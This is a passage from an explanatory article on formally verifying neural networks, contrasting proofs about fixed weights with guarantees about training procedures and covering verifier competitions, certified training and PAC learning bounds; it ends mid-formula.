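# Verifying a trained model and verifying the process that trains it

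## Three things one can prove about a system that learns

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that hardware or software meets a stated requirement. Aircraft makers apply it to onboard software alongside ordinary testing, because a proof covers every input the requirement names rather than only those somebody tried. Researchers have since applied it to neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour comes from training on examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote.

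A system that keeps learning after release poses a difficulty for proof that ordinary software mostly lacks. For the purposes of a proof, a neural network is a long list of numbers. Further training changes those numbers, so a proof about the old ones does not cover the network now in use. The owner can then try to prove something about the new numbers, about the procedure that produces them, or about every version that the procedure will ever put into service. These are separate theorems with separate assumptions, and it is easy to prove one when the situation calls for another.

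Compilers pose a similar problem. A compiler translates source code into machine code, and if it introduces an error, a proof about the source may not hold for the machine code. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) notes that the international standard for avionics software accepts source-level verification for the compiled program only if the compilation is certified too. One answer is CompCert, a C compiler whose developers proved that the machine code it produces matches the source, provided the source has no undefined behaviour. The proof covers every such program, so it doesn't have to be repeated for each one.

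Machine learning has nothing so general for training. Most of the methods Urban and Miné surveyed in 2021 verify trained models, and only a few deal with training or data preparation. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) likewise takes the network as given until its final chapter.

### Models, training and specifications

A model is a function, usually written $f_\theta(x)$, where $x$ is the input and $\theta$ is a set of adjustable numbers called weights. In a neural network, the function is a stack of layers, each of which multiplies its inputs by weights, adds an offset and applies a simple nonlinear function, often one that turns negative values into zero. Real networks can have billions of weights, but a model with one weight, $f_w(x) = wx$, is enough to show how the proofs differ.

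A learning algorithm turns data into weights. The common kind is gradient descent. It starts from some initial weights, measures the model's error on a few examples with a formula called the loss, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \alpha \, \nabla_\theta L$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $\nabla_\theta L$ is its slope with respect to the weights, and $\alpha$ is the learning rate, which sets the step size. The trained weights depend on the data $D$ and on random choices $r$, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples, so we can write them as $A(D, r)$, where $A$ is the training algorithm.

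A specification is a precisely stated property that the system must have. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) gives the typical form as a precondition $P$ on the input and a postcondition $Q$ on the output, where $Q(f(x))$ must hold whenever $P(x)$ holds. In its example, ACAS Xu, a set of prototype networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft, must not advise "clear of conflict" if another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. For the one-weight model, let the precondition be that $x$ lies between 0 and 2 and the postcondition be that $f_w(x)$ lies between −1 and 1.

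Such a requirement covers inputs outside any data set. Cordeiro and colleagues make this point about robustness, the property that a small change to an input causes only a small change to the output. A network cannot learn robustness from the training data alone, so somebody has to state the requirement and check that the network meets it.

### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier is a program that takes a model and a specification and tries to determine whether the model meets the specification. It is sound if it never declares a false property true, and complete if it can confirm every true property. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) uses a stricter definition of completeness, which requires the verifier to produce either a proof or a counterexample for any network in finite time.

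Urban's lecture slides *Formal Methods for Machine Learning Pipelines* (2024) illustrate the difference with a shopping bill. Four items cost €2.25, €2.95, €3.65 and €5.35, for a total of €14.20. Rounding each price up to a whole euro gives €16. The method is sound in the sense that the true bill cannot exceed the rounded sum, so a shopper with €20 can be sure of having enough. A shopper with €15 also has enough but gets a false alarm, because the rounded sum is more than €15. Rounding up to half euros gives exactly €15 and removes the false alarm, but the arithmetic is harder.

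Many neural network verifiers work this way, by computing a range that is sure to contain the true outputs. When the range is too wide, the verifier ends in what *FAME* (2026) calls a "don't know" state, though the property may well be true. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) reserves "verification" for methods that are both sound and complete and uses "certification" for those that are sound but incomplete, while Urban and Miné use "verification" for both.

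Soundness matters more than completeness for safety, because a false "yes" can lead to an accident, whereas a "don't know" only causes delay. But soundness holds only under certain conditions. Urban and Miné point out that complete verifiers typically reason about exact real numbers, whereas computers round, and *SoundnessBench* (2024) adds that bugs can make a verifier unsound even when its design is sound.

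### One set of weights

Write $\varphi(\theta)$ for the statement that the model with weights $\theta$ meets the specification. A claim about a fixed model is that statement for one given $\theta$:

$$\varphi(\theta): \quad \text{for all } x, \; P(x) \Rightarrow Q(f_\theta(x))$$

The words "for all" range only over inputs, and the weights are constants. Aviation regulators call a model with fixed weights "learned" rather than "learning".

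In the one-weight example, the product $wx$ is furthest from zero at $x = 2$, so the output stays within the limit exactly when $2|w| \le 1$, or $|w| \le 0.5$. This proves that the model with $w = 0.4$ passes, and its largest output is 0.8. It also gives the full set of passing weights, which is the interval from −0.5 to 0.5. Nobody can describe the full set of passing weights for a large network, though some methods certify a connected region of weights around the current ones.

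The proof does not depend on how the weights were produced. It would be the same whether an engineer trained $w = 0.4$ on excellent data or typed it in by hand. This makes the claim easy to state and, when a verifier can handle the network, very strong. It also means that the claim no longer applies if the weights change, unless the proof already covered the new values.

### The procedure that produces the weights

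Suppose the model learns from one more example, with input $x = 1$ and correct answer (the label) $y = 1$, which is within the output limit. With the squared error $(wx - y)^2$ as the loss, the slope with respect to $w$ is $2x(wx - y) = 2(0.4 - 1) = -1.2$. At a learning rate of 0.1, the step adds 0.12 to the weight, making it 0.52. Now $f(2) = 1.04$, which exceeds the output limit.

The example was correct, and the model got closer to the right answer at $x = 1$. The violation appeared at $x = 2$, where there was no data. More steps on the same example would push $w$ towards 1 and the output at $x = 2$ towards twice the limit.

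A claim about a learning algorithm tries to exclude this in advance. In its strict form it covers all permitted data:

$$\text{for all permitted } D: \quad \varphi(A(D, r))$$

The single step above refutes the claim if "permitted" means only that labels lie between −1 and 1. We can repair the claim in two ways.

One is to permit less. Suppose every label satisfies $|y| \le x/2$. The update can be rearranged as

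$$w_{\text{new}} = (1 - 0.2x^2)\,w + 0.2x^2 \cdot \frac{y}{x}$$

For $x$ above 0 and up to 2, the factor $0.2x^2$ is at most 0.8, so the new weight is a weighted average of the old weight and $y/x$. The old weight is in $[-0.5, 0.5]$ by assumption, and $y/x$ is in the same interval by the rule on labels, so the new weight is too. At $x = 0$ the slope is zero and the weight does not change. Hence $w$ never leaves the interval, whatever the order or number of examples.

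This argument depends on the learning rate. Above 0.125, the factor can exceed 1, and then the step overshoots. At a rate of 0.2, a model with $w = -0.5$ that learns from the permitted example $x = 2$, $y = 1$ jumps to $w = 1.1$. So the theorem applies to the algorithm together with its settings. Similarly, Sosnin and colleagues, who compute guarantees of this strict kind for neural networks, state that their certificates hold only if the training settings, the starting weights and the order of the data all stay fixed.

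The other repair is to clip $w$ after each step, so that a value above 0.5 becomes 0.5 and a value below −0.5 becomes −0.5. This needs no assumption about the data. The drawback is that the model can never fit the point (1, 1), because its output at $x = 1$ cannot exceed 0.5. However, no model of this form can both fit that point and obey the limit, since fitting it takes $w = 1$, which gives an output of 2 at $x = 2$. Clipping makes this conflict between data and specification visible as a persistent error. The rule on labels assumes that the conflict will not come up, and if nobody checks the labels, that assumption can fail unnoticed.

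For many properties and data sources a guarantee over all permitted data is out of reach, and the claim takes a probabilistic form:

$$\Pr_{D,\,r}\big[\varphi(A(D, r))\big] \ge 1 - \delta$$

Here $\delta$ is the tolerated probability of failure, taken over the draw of the data and the random choices in training. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, build their framework on a constraint of this form. They stress that it defines which algorithms are acceptable, whereas the standard approach defines which solutions are acceptable. This moves the burden of ensuring good behavior from the person who applies the algorithm to the person who designs it.

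In a toy version, the algorithm starts at $w = 0.4$ and takes one step on a random example. With probability 0.99 the example is (1, 0.5), which moves the weight to 0.42. With probability 0.01 it is (1, 1), which moves the weight to 0.52. The algorithm therefore meets the specification with probability 0.99, so the claim is true for $\delta = 0.01$. The claim would be false for this $\delta$ if the second example were more common, because the probability depends on the data source.

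### Weights that keep changing

A system that learns in use produces a series of models $\theta_0, \theta_1, \theta_2$ and so on. A claim about a sequence of updates covers them all:

$$\text{for all } t: \quad \varphi(\theta_t), \qquad \text{where } \theta_{t+1} = A_t(\theta_t, D_t, r_t)$$

$A_t$ is the learning procedure at step $t$, started from the current weights. The new quantifier over $t$ is the obvious change, but the data $D_t$ are harder to handle because they may depend on what earlier versions of the system did.

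Thomas and colleagues give an example of one link in this chain. Their algorithm improves a policy for choosing insulin doses in type 1 diabetes by learning from records of days on which the patient followed an initial policy. In their experiment, these days were simulated. The initial policy therefore affects the data used to produce the next one. If the patient adopts the new policy and the algorithm runs again, it learns from records affected by that policy, and the cycle repeats for as long as the system learns.

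The one-weight model shows how this can defeat a guarantee that looked adequate. Let the input always be $x = 1$, and suppose that users respond to each output by asking for 0.1 more. At $w = 0.4$ the output is 0.4 and the label is 0.5, which satisfies the rule $|y| \le x/2$, so an audit of the first batch of data would find no violation. If the developer collected that label once and trained on it forever, the weight would approach 0.5 and never pass it. If the developer instead collects a new label after each update, each step raises $w$ by 0.02. The second label is already 0.52, which breaks the rule. After five updates $w$ is 0.50, and after six it is 0.52, so the model's output breaks the rule too.

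Both repairs still work here if somebody enforces them at every step. Clipping does not depend on the data. The label rule works if the system rejects each offending label as it arrives, because the averaging argument applies to any starting weight in the interval. This extends the guarantee from one update to all of them. If every permitted update takes every weight in some safe set to a weight in the same set, then by induction a system that starts in the set stays there. A guarantee that holds only from one particular starting point covers only the first update.

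The work of Sosnin and colleagues is close to this boundary. For each step of training, they compute a set containing every weight the algorithm could have reached by then, so their bounds cover all $t$. But the permitted data are variations on one data set fixed beforehand, such as those with up to $n$ examples altered. The guarantee covers user feedback only as long as the resulting data stay within those variations.

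Proving that each update has a 0.99 probability of passing is weaker than proving a 0.99 probability that all the updates pass. Only the second is a claim about the whole sequence of updates.

### A good model from a bad algorithm, and the reverse

A claim about a fixed model does not imply anything about the algorithm that made it. An algorithm that ignores its data and picks $w$ at random between −10 and 10 meets the specification one time in twenty. If it happens to return 0.4, the proof for $w = 0.4$ is still valid, but the next run will probably return a value that fails the specification.

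A probabilistic guarantee about an algorithm also doesn't establish that the particular model it returned is safe. In the toy version above, the guarantee of 0.99 is true, but the developer may still have a model with $w = 0.52$, which fails. Thomas and colleagues distinguish the probability that a given solution will cause undesirable behaviour from the probability that an algorithm will return a solution with a high chance of causing it. They treat the first as a property of the solution, whatever data anyone has. Calling the model with $w = 0.52$ "99% safe" would therefore be a mistake, because the 99% describes the procedure that produced it.

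How much this matters depends on whether anyone can check the individual model. A model with one weight can be checked with a single multiplication, and it would be foolish to rely on the algorithm's record instead. If the network is too large for any verifier, or the property depends on an unknown population of future users, the guarantee about the algorithm may be the best one available. In that case, 0.99 is a reasonable level of confidence that a particular model has the property, before learning anything else about that model.

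The strict form of the algorithm claim, by contrast, is that every permitted data set leads to a model that meets the specification. If that is true, this model meets it too, provided it came from that algorithm, those settings and permitted data. Someone who receives a file of weights cannot tell from the file whether the model was trained that way. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) treats this as a problem between a prover, who trained the model, and a verifier, who wants evidence that particular weights came from particular data. The brute-force solution is to repeat the entire training run and compare the results. Handing over a log of intermediate weights takes less work, but the log is easy to fake. For instance, the prover can declare that training started from the final weights.

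## Proofs about a network whose weights are fixed

Proving that the one-weight model met its specification took a single multiplication. Proving this for a network with thousands of neurons, each applying a nonlinear function, takes more work because the proof has to cover infinitely many inputs as they pass through every layer.

### Bounds, splits and solvers

Take a network with two inputs and two hidden neurons:

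$$y = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$$

ReLU turns negative values into zero and leaves other values unchanged. Suppose both inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the specification is that $y$ is at least −0.5.

Many verifiers first search for a counterexample, often by running gradient descent on the input instead of the weights. One counterexample is enough to disprove the property. Here none exists, so the verifier has to find a proof.

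The simplest method passes ranges through the network. The sum $x_1 + x_2$ lies in [0, 2], and ReLU leaves that range unchanged. The difference $x_1 - x_2$ lies in [−1, 1], which ReLU turns into [0, 1]. Subtracting the second range from the first puts $y$ in [−1, 2]. The true range is [0, 2], so the property holds, but the bound of −1 is too loose to prove it. The bound is loose because the method treats the two neurons as independent, even though an output of −1 would need $x_1 = 0$ for the first neuron and $x_1 = 1$ for the second.

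The verifier can now split the problem into two cases, depending on the sign of $x_1 - x_2$, the input to the neuron whose behaviour is uncertain. If $x_1 \le x_2$, that neuron outputs zero and $y = x_1 + x_2$, which is at least 0. If $x_1 \ge x_2$, the neuron passes its input through and $y = (x_1 + x_2) - (x_1 - x_2) = 2x_2$, which is also at least 0. The two cases cover every input, so the property is proved.

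The second case works only because the algebra came before the bounds. Someone who bounded $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$ separately would get −1 again. Modern verifiers therefore carry linear formulas from layer to layer instead of bare ranges. When a neuron's input $z$ runs from $l < 0$ to $u > 0$, its output lies on or below a straight line:

$$\text{ReLU}(z) \le \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l}$$

In the example, $l = -1$ and $u = 1$, so the uncertain neuron outputs at most $\tfrac12(x_1 - x_2 + 1)$. Substituting this gives $y \ge \tfrac12 x_1 + \tfrac32 x_2 - \tfrac12$, which is never below −0.5. Linear bounds therefore narrowly prove the property without a split. If the specification had required $y$ to be at least −0.1, the verifier would have had to split.

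Branch and bound combines the two ideas. The verifier bounds the output, stops if the bound proves the property, and otherwise splits the problem and bounds each part. It can split on neurons, as above, or cut the input region into smaller boxes. It drops the parts that pass and keeps working on the harder ones.

Once every uncertain neuron in a part has a fixed state, the network is linear there, and a linear programming solver can find the exact minimum. A solver can also take over earlier if each uncertain neuron gets a variable $a$ that must be 0 or 1. For the neuron in the example, with output $h$ and input $z$, the constraints are

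$$h \ge 0, \quad h \ge z, \quad h \le a, \quad h \le z + 1 - a$$

Setting $a = 0$ forces $h = 0$, and setting $a = 1$ forces $h = z$. The solver searches over both $a$ and the inputs. With enough time and exact arithmetic, either approach gives a yes-or-no answer for any ReLU network with linear constraints on its inputs and outputs, so the method is complete. But $k$ uncertain neurons can produce $2^k$ cases.

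### ACAS Xu and the worst case

The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks were the field's first standard test. There are 45 of them, each with five inputs describing the two aircraft, 300 neurons in six layers, and five outputs that score the possible turn advisories. If a proof had to consider each of the 300 neurons both on and off, there would be about $2 \times 10^{90}$ cases.

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, a solver that extends the simplex method for linear constraints to networks with ReLU neurons. It considers a neuron's active and inactive cases separately only when it has to, which avoids most of the combinations. They also proved that the verification problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every instance quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

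The proof turns logic puzzles into networks. Let the inputs $p$, $q$ and $r$ stand for statements, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The neuron $\text{ReLU}(1 - p - q - r)$ outputs 1 if all three are false and 0 otherwise, so it tests the clause "p or q or r". A network with one such neuron per clause, plus some that penalise inputs between 0 and 1, reaches a certain output only if some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore solve every such puzzle quickly.

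Trained networks are often easier to verify than the worst case. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) shows the progress on ACAS Xu. The original verification runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2025, with a limit of 116 seconds per question, three tools settled all 186 questions in the benchmark, proving the property in 139 and finding a counterexample in the other 47.

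### What current verifiers can prove

VNN-COMP is an annual competition in which the organisers run every verification tool on rented machines of equal cost. Each question, or instance, consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. A correct answer gains 10 points, a wrong one loses 150, and "don't know" scores nothing.

Seven tools finished the 2025 competition. The winner, α,β-CROWN, uses linear bounds and branch and bound on graphics processors, an approach on which Kaulen and colleagues think the best tools are converging. It solved 2,575 of the 2,699 instances in the main track, or 95%. NeuralSAT, which adds techniques from logic solvers, came second with 90%. These are the winner's results on some of the benchmarks, including two (the vision transformers and VGGNet16) from outside the main track:

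| Benchmark | Weights per network | Instances | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP (sentence classification) | 4,000 | 1,080 | 433 | 647 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 125 | 0 | 75 |
| CORA (images) | 575,000–1.1 million | 180 | 22 | 131 | 27 |
| CIFAR-100 (images) | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 100 | 29 | 71 |
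| TinyImageNet (images) | 3.6 million | 200 | 137 | 38 | 25 |
| VGGNet16 (images) | 138 million | 18 | 17 | 1 | 0 |

The 95% depends on which instances the benchmarks include. The tiny safeNLP networks supply 40% of the main-track instances, and all 124 unsolved instances come from image classification. The people who propose a benchmark also choose how hard it is. For CIFAR-100, they removed the images that a basic bounding method could handle, so the 71 failures out of 200 overstate the difficulty of a typical image.

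A network's size alone is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. The winner solved every VGGNet16 instance, though some of them let only a single pixel vary. It failed on 75 of 200 instances with vision transformers about two thousand times smaller than VGGNet16, even though the team behind that benchmark had already reduced the number of layers to make verification feasible. Transformers contain more kinds of nonlinear function than ReLU networks do.

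Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a larger contest, with 13 tools, 553 networks and 3,618 instances. α,β-CROWN won again. Second place went to Vibecheck, which a team at Stony Brook University built in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool. The largest network still had 138 million weights, whereas large language models have billions.

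### Networks inside control loops

A proof that an aircraft stays in the air has to include the physics, because keeping the controller's output in range doesn't guarantee it. Each command changes the aircraft's state, and the new state is the controller's next input. For each step of the run, a verifier computes a set that contains every state the aircraft could be in, passes it through the network to get a range of commands, and uses the equations of motion to get the next set of states. Any overestimate in one step carries into the next.

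ARCH-COMP, a sister competition without rankings, tests this. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) presents results for four tools on 12 benchmarks, including cruise control, pendulums, a quadrotor and spacecraft docking. The benchmarks contain 23 instances, of which the tools together proved 14 and refuted 7. The two still open are spacecraft docking and balancing a pole on a cart. None of the controllers has more than a thousand neurons, and the verdicts have barely changed since 2025.

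The two open problems are hard for different reasons. In the docking problem, the specification is nonlinear because it ties the craft's speed to its distance from the other craft, and both are square roots of sums of squares. In the cart problem, the controller acts every 0.02 seconds for ten seconds, so looseness can build up over 500 rounds. CORA, one of the tools, could prove the cart property only after shrinking the range of starting states to 40% of its original width in each dimension.

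When a tool cannot verify a network for every state in the starting set, researchers often shrink the set. JuliaReach, another of the tools, could not verify the quadrotor for starting positions and speeds within 0.4 of zero. It succeeded for those within 0.004, which is a valid proof but covers a much smaller set of flights.

### What a certificate assumes

A certificate applies to only one network, but benchmark designers often have to alter a system before a verifier can read it. One VNN-COMP benchmark comes from a database index in which one network routes each query to one of several others. Verifiers handled this routing poorly, so the proposers trained a single larger network to replace the whole tree of networks. A proof about the replacement doesn't cover the original, because the two have different weights.

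The input region must also be stated in numbers, and it can be very small. In the MetaRoom benchmark, typical regions allow a robot's camera to move by a hundredth of a millimetre or turn by 0.00025 degrees. Image benchmarks often take one photograph and let each pixel vary slightly, so the proof covers only that photograph and its near copies. In ACAS Xu, by contrast, a region can cover a meaningful range of flight situations, because there are only five inputs and all are physical quantities.

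The gap is wider for language. The safeNLP benchmark concerns questions such as whether the user is talking to a robot. A language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and the verifier then checks a small classifier on a box around the numbers for known paraphrases. The proof covers neither the language model nor a new paraphrase whose numbers fall outside the box, even if any human reader would see that it means the same thing.

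A specification can also miss what people care about. In VerticalCAS, an ARCH-COMP benchmark, networks advise a pilot to climb or descend, and the specification requires a safe distance between aircraft whatever acceleration the pilot chooses within the advisory. Some tools could not handle this, so the organisers let them fix the pilot's choice in advance. The system is safe for two of the four initial climb rates if the pilot always chooses the middle acceleration, but for only one if the pilot always chooses the acceleration that brings the aircraft closest together. Readers therefore need to know which choice the proof assumed to interpret a "verified" result.

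How a tool models the controller's timing matters in the same way. immrax models the controller as reacting continuously, whereas the controllers in the benchmarks update at fixed intervals. On the single pendulum, the other three tools proved the property and immrax refuted it. Neither result is an error, because the tools analyzed two different systems.

Finally, a certificate relies on the deployed computer doing the same arithmetic as the verifier. Computers round, so the result can depend on the order of operations. In standard double precision, adding 0.1 and 0.2 and then 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding 0.2 and 0.3 and then 0.1 gives 0.6. An output limit of 0.6 would hold on one machine and fail on another that adds in a different order. Kaulen and colleagues encountered this problem in 2025, when some counterexamples violated a specification on one machine but not on another.

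A verifier can allow for rounding by moving each lower bound down and each upper bound up. PyRAT came third in both years, and its developers claim that it is sound under floating-point arithmetic. In 2026 they limited this claim to ordinary processors, although PyRAT also runs on graphics processors.

### When the verifier is wrong

Anyone can easily check a counterexample by running the network on it. In the 2026 competition, this check exposed a last-minute bug that made a new tool called Agate produce invalid counterexamples. There is no such check when a tool answers that the property holds, so the competition catches a false answer of this kind only if another tool finds a counterexample.

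SoundnessBench gets round this by training networks to have counterexamples that standard searches tend to miss. Every property in it is false, so any claimed proof is an error. On the 50 instances in the 2025 competition, α,β-CROWN found all the counterexamples. NeuralSAT found 30 and claimed 12 proofs, while CORA found none and claimed 18. The α,β-CROWN team also proposed the benchmark, which matters when comparing the tools, but the false proofs are errors regardless of who proposed it.

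The official scoring missed them. Kaulen and colleagues scored the competition twice, first accepting only counterexamples that broke the specification exactly when replayed on the evaluation machine, and then allowing a deviation of one millionth. These are the incorrect results (or missing counterexamples) in the main track:

| Tool | Exact replay | Small tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 |
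| nnenum | 0 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |

The rise is 12 for NeuralSAT and 18 for CORA, equal to the number of false proofs each tool produced on SoundnessBench. Under exact replay, both tools had earned points for those proofs.

NNV's 19 errors come from CIFAR-100. It reported proofs for 190 of the 200 instances, but α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 29, so at least 19 of the reported proofs must be wrong. NNV ranked first on this benchmark under exact replay and last under the small tolerance. One of NNV's methods for large networks gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain the errors.

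SobolBox is different because it was never presented as sound. It samples carefully chosen inputs, searches for the extremes of the output, and reports that a property holds if it finds no violation. Its results on safeNLP illustrate how far testing is from proof. It declared 795 properties true, but counterexamples from α,β-CROWN showed that at most 433 could be.

Ladner and colleagues explain that adding a tolerance to a specification changes the property being checked, so one tool can correctly prove the original property while another correctly refutes the relaxed one. Their 2026 rule requires a counterexample's input to meet the specification exactly. If the output misses a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the organisers can't use the counterexample to penalise another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues concede that borderline cases still depend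 on the software that runs the network.

The more lasting remedy would be to make verifiers output a proof that a small, separate program can check, which the competition's organisers name as a long-term goal. This would matter most for tools whose code few people have read closely, which could easily include a tool written largely by an AI in two months. Until then, accepting a result as "verified" partly depends on trusting several thousand lines of the verifier's code.

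### Training a network to be easier to verify

Two networks that compute the same function can differ greatly in how hard they are to verify. The Relusplitter benchmark exploits this by rewriting networks into equivalent ones with more uncertain neurons. In 2025, α,β-CROWN solved only 78% of the benchmark's instances, which include both original and rewritten networks.

Certified training works in the opposite direction. It adds the verifier's own bounds to the training loss, so that gradient descent looks for weights that both fit the data and are easy to verify. To see the effect, give the earlier network an adjustable weight $a$:

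$$y = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - a\,\text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$$

For positive $a$, simple ranges give a lower bound of $-a$, so they prove "at least −0.5" only if $a$ is 0.5 or less. Suppose the data favour $a = 1$, with an error of $(a - 1)^2$. Certified training adds a penalty for every bit by which the bound misses the target:

$$L(a) = (a - 1)^2 + \lambda \max(0,\; a - 0.5)$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts. For $\lambda$ up to 1, the minimum is at $a = 1 - \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 1$, training ends at $a = 0.5$, and the kind of verifier that needs the least compute can confirm the property without a split. The resulting network fits worse than the one with $a = 1$ and is no safer, because the network with $a = 1$ already met the specification and was only harder to verify.

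An ARCH-COMP benchmark compares the two kinds of training on controllers for a robot that must reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. Both controllers have two hidden layers of 64 neurons. One was trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, and the other by a method that updates the weights using whole sets of states instead of single points. Both met the specification, but the set-based training made this easier to verify. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the ordinary controller and 2.3 seconds to verify the set-trained one. CROWN-Reach, a relative of α,β-CROWN, had to split the starting region into 640 pieces for the first and 25 for the second. JuliaReach could verify only the second.

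Certified training makes a provable network more likely but does not guarantee one, because the training objective balances the penalty against fit to the data. With $\lambda = 0.4$ in the example, training converges to $a = 0.8$, where the bound is −0.8 and the simple proof fails. Even when the penalty reaches zero, that result applies only to the training inputs and the current weights, which change at the next step. Developers therefore get the guarantee by running a verifier on the finished network. Bounding all the networks that training could produce requires other methods.

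### What happens to the proof when the weights change

The proof for $a = 1$ relied on a cancellation. In the case $x_1 \ge x_2$, the two $x_1$ terms disappeared and left $2x_2$. For other values of $a$ the output in that case is

$$y = (1 - a)\,x_1 + (1 + a)\,x_2$$

Suppose an update moves the weight to 1.4. The smallest output is now −0.4, at $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$. The specification still holds, but the old proof is invalid because one of its steps is now false. With a weight of 1.6, the smallest output is −0.6, and the specification fails.

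Testing could easily miss the difference. Wherever $x_1 \le x_2$, the second neuron is off and $a$ has no effect, so the networks with weights 1, 1.4 and 1.6 give the same output on half of all permitted inputs. A developer who tested only on that half would see no change in behaviour after either update.

The safe course is to verify the new weights, perhaps reusing parts of the old proof if the change is small. Whether that is practical depends on how often the weights change. For the quadrotor, whose controller has three hidden layers of 64 neurons, Sasaki and colleagues list verification times of 33 seconds for CORA and 58 minutes for CROWN-Reach. If the controller learned from every flight and updated its weights every ten seconds, the weights would be replaced before either tool could finish its proof.

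## Statistical guarantees about a learning algorithm

A guarantee about the learning algorithm avoids this race because it covers whatever weights training produces next. Most such guarantees are statistical. They concern how often a model errs on data from some source and hold with a stated probability.

### Probably approximately correct

The theory goes back to Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, who asked which concepts a machine can learn from examples in a reasonable number of steps. An algorithm $A$ learns a class of models in the "probably approximately correct" (PAC) sense if, for any tolerated error $\varepsilon$ and failure probability $\delta$, some number of training examples is enough to ensure that

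$$\Pr_{D}\big[\text{error}(A(D)) \le \varepsilon\big] \ge 1 - \delta$$

The error is the share of new cases that the model gets wrong. "Approximately" refers to $\varepsilon$ and "probably" to $\delta$. The same number of examples must be enough for every data source, as long as the examples are independent draws from it and some model in the class makes no mistakes.

*A Formal Proof of PAC Learnability for Decision Stumps* (Tassarotti, Vajjha and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a blood test. Patients have a disease if their level of some protein is at or below an unknown threshold $t$. The algorithm takes data from $n$ patients whose status doctors already know, and estimates $t$ as the highest level among the sick ones. That estimate cannot exceed $t$, so the model misclassifies only patients whose level is between the estimate and $t$.

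If at least one training patient falls in the interval just below $t$ that contains a share $\varepsilon$ of the population, the estimate also lies in it, and the error is at most $\varepsilon$. All $n$ patients miss the interval with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. For an error of at most 5% with 99% confidence, 90 patients are enough, because $0.95^{90}$ is just under 0.01.

Real data rarely allow a perfect model. "Agnostic" PAC learning doesn't assume that one exists and requires only that the algorithm's model be at most $\varepsilon$ worse than the best one in the class.

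### The price of covering every model

Suppose a developer has a finished model and wants to know its error rate. She runs it on $n$ fresh examples and counts the mistakes. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, the measured rate is off by more than $\varepsilon$ with probability at most $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. Setting this equal to $\delta$ gives

$$n = \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

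Estimating a model's error to within 0.05 with 99% confidence takes 1,060 examples, whether the model has one weight or a trillion.

The formula requires that the test examples had no influence on the choice of model. Training examples fail this condition because the algorithm picks a model for doing well on them. If 1,024 people each guess the results of ten coin tosses, on average one of them will get all ten right, but that person will still be wrong half the time in future.

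Uniform convergence deals with this by covering every model in the class $H$ at once. With probability $1-\delta$, the measured error of every model is within $\varepsilon$ of its true error, so it no longer matters which one the algorithm picks or why. The simplest proof adds up the failure probabilities of all the models, which puts the size of the class into the formula:

$$n = \frac{\ln(2|H|/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

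For $2^{20}$ models, about a million, this comes to 3,833 examples, which is less than four times the number needed for one model. Each doubling of the class adds only 139 examples. The result also covers later updates, as long as the data source stays the same and every new model belongs to the original class. It may not hold for a learner that can enlarge its own class.

Neural networks belong to far larger classes. If a network's weights take up $b$ bits, the class can have as many as $2^b$ members. *Certifying the True Error* (Bagnall and Stewart, 2019) computes guarantees for a small network that reads handwritten digits, with one hidden layer of ten neurons and 16-bit weights totaling 127,104 bits. By the formula above, guaranteeing that accuracy on new images is within 0.05 of training accuracy would take 17.6 million examples, and the training set had 240,000. The network got 95.8%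 of its training images right, but the bound guaranteed only 53% on new ones. Storing the weights in two bits each lowered training accuracy to 92.5% but raised the guarantee to 77%. Testing the 16-bit network on 40,000 images kept out of training gave a guarantee of 94%.

So a developer who can spare test data gets a much better guarantee for one network by testing it than by relying on uniform convergence. Uniform convergence is useful when data are too scarce to set any aside, or when someone needs to know before training how many examples to collect.

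Many classes are infinite, including the thresholds in the blood test. For these, the VC dimension $d$ replaces the size of the class. It is the largest number of inputs that models in the class can label in every possible way. Thresholds have $d = 1$ because a threshold can label one patient either way, but with two patients no threshold marks the higher level as sick and the lower one as healthy. The number of examples needed for agnostic learning is proportional to $(d + \ln(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$, and a class with infinite VC dimension is not PAC learnable.

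### Bounds that depend on what the algorithm does

Uniform convergence pays for every model in the class, including those the algorithm would never return. PAC-Bayes bounds pay according to how far training moved. Before seeing the data, the developer assigns probabilities $P$ to the models. After training she has new probabilities $Q$, and each prediction comes from a model drawn at random from $Q$. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over $m$ training examples, every choice of $Q$ satisfies

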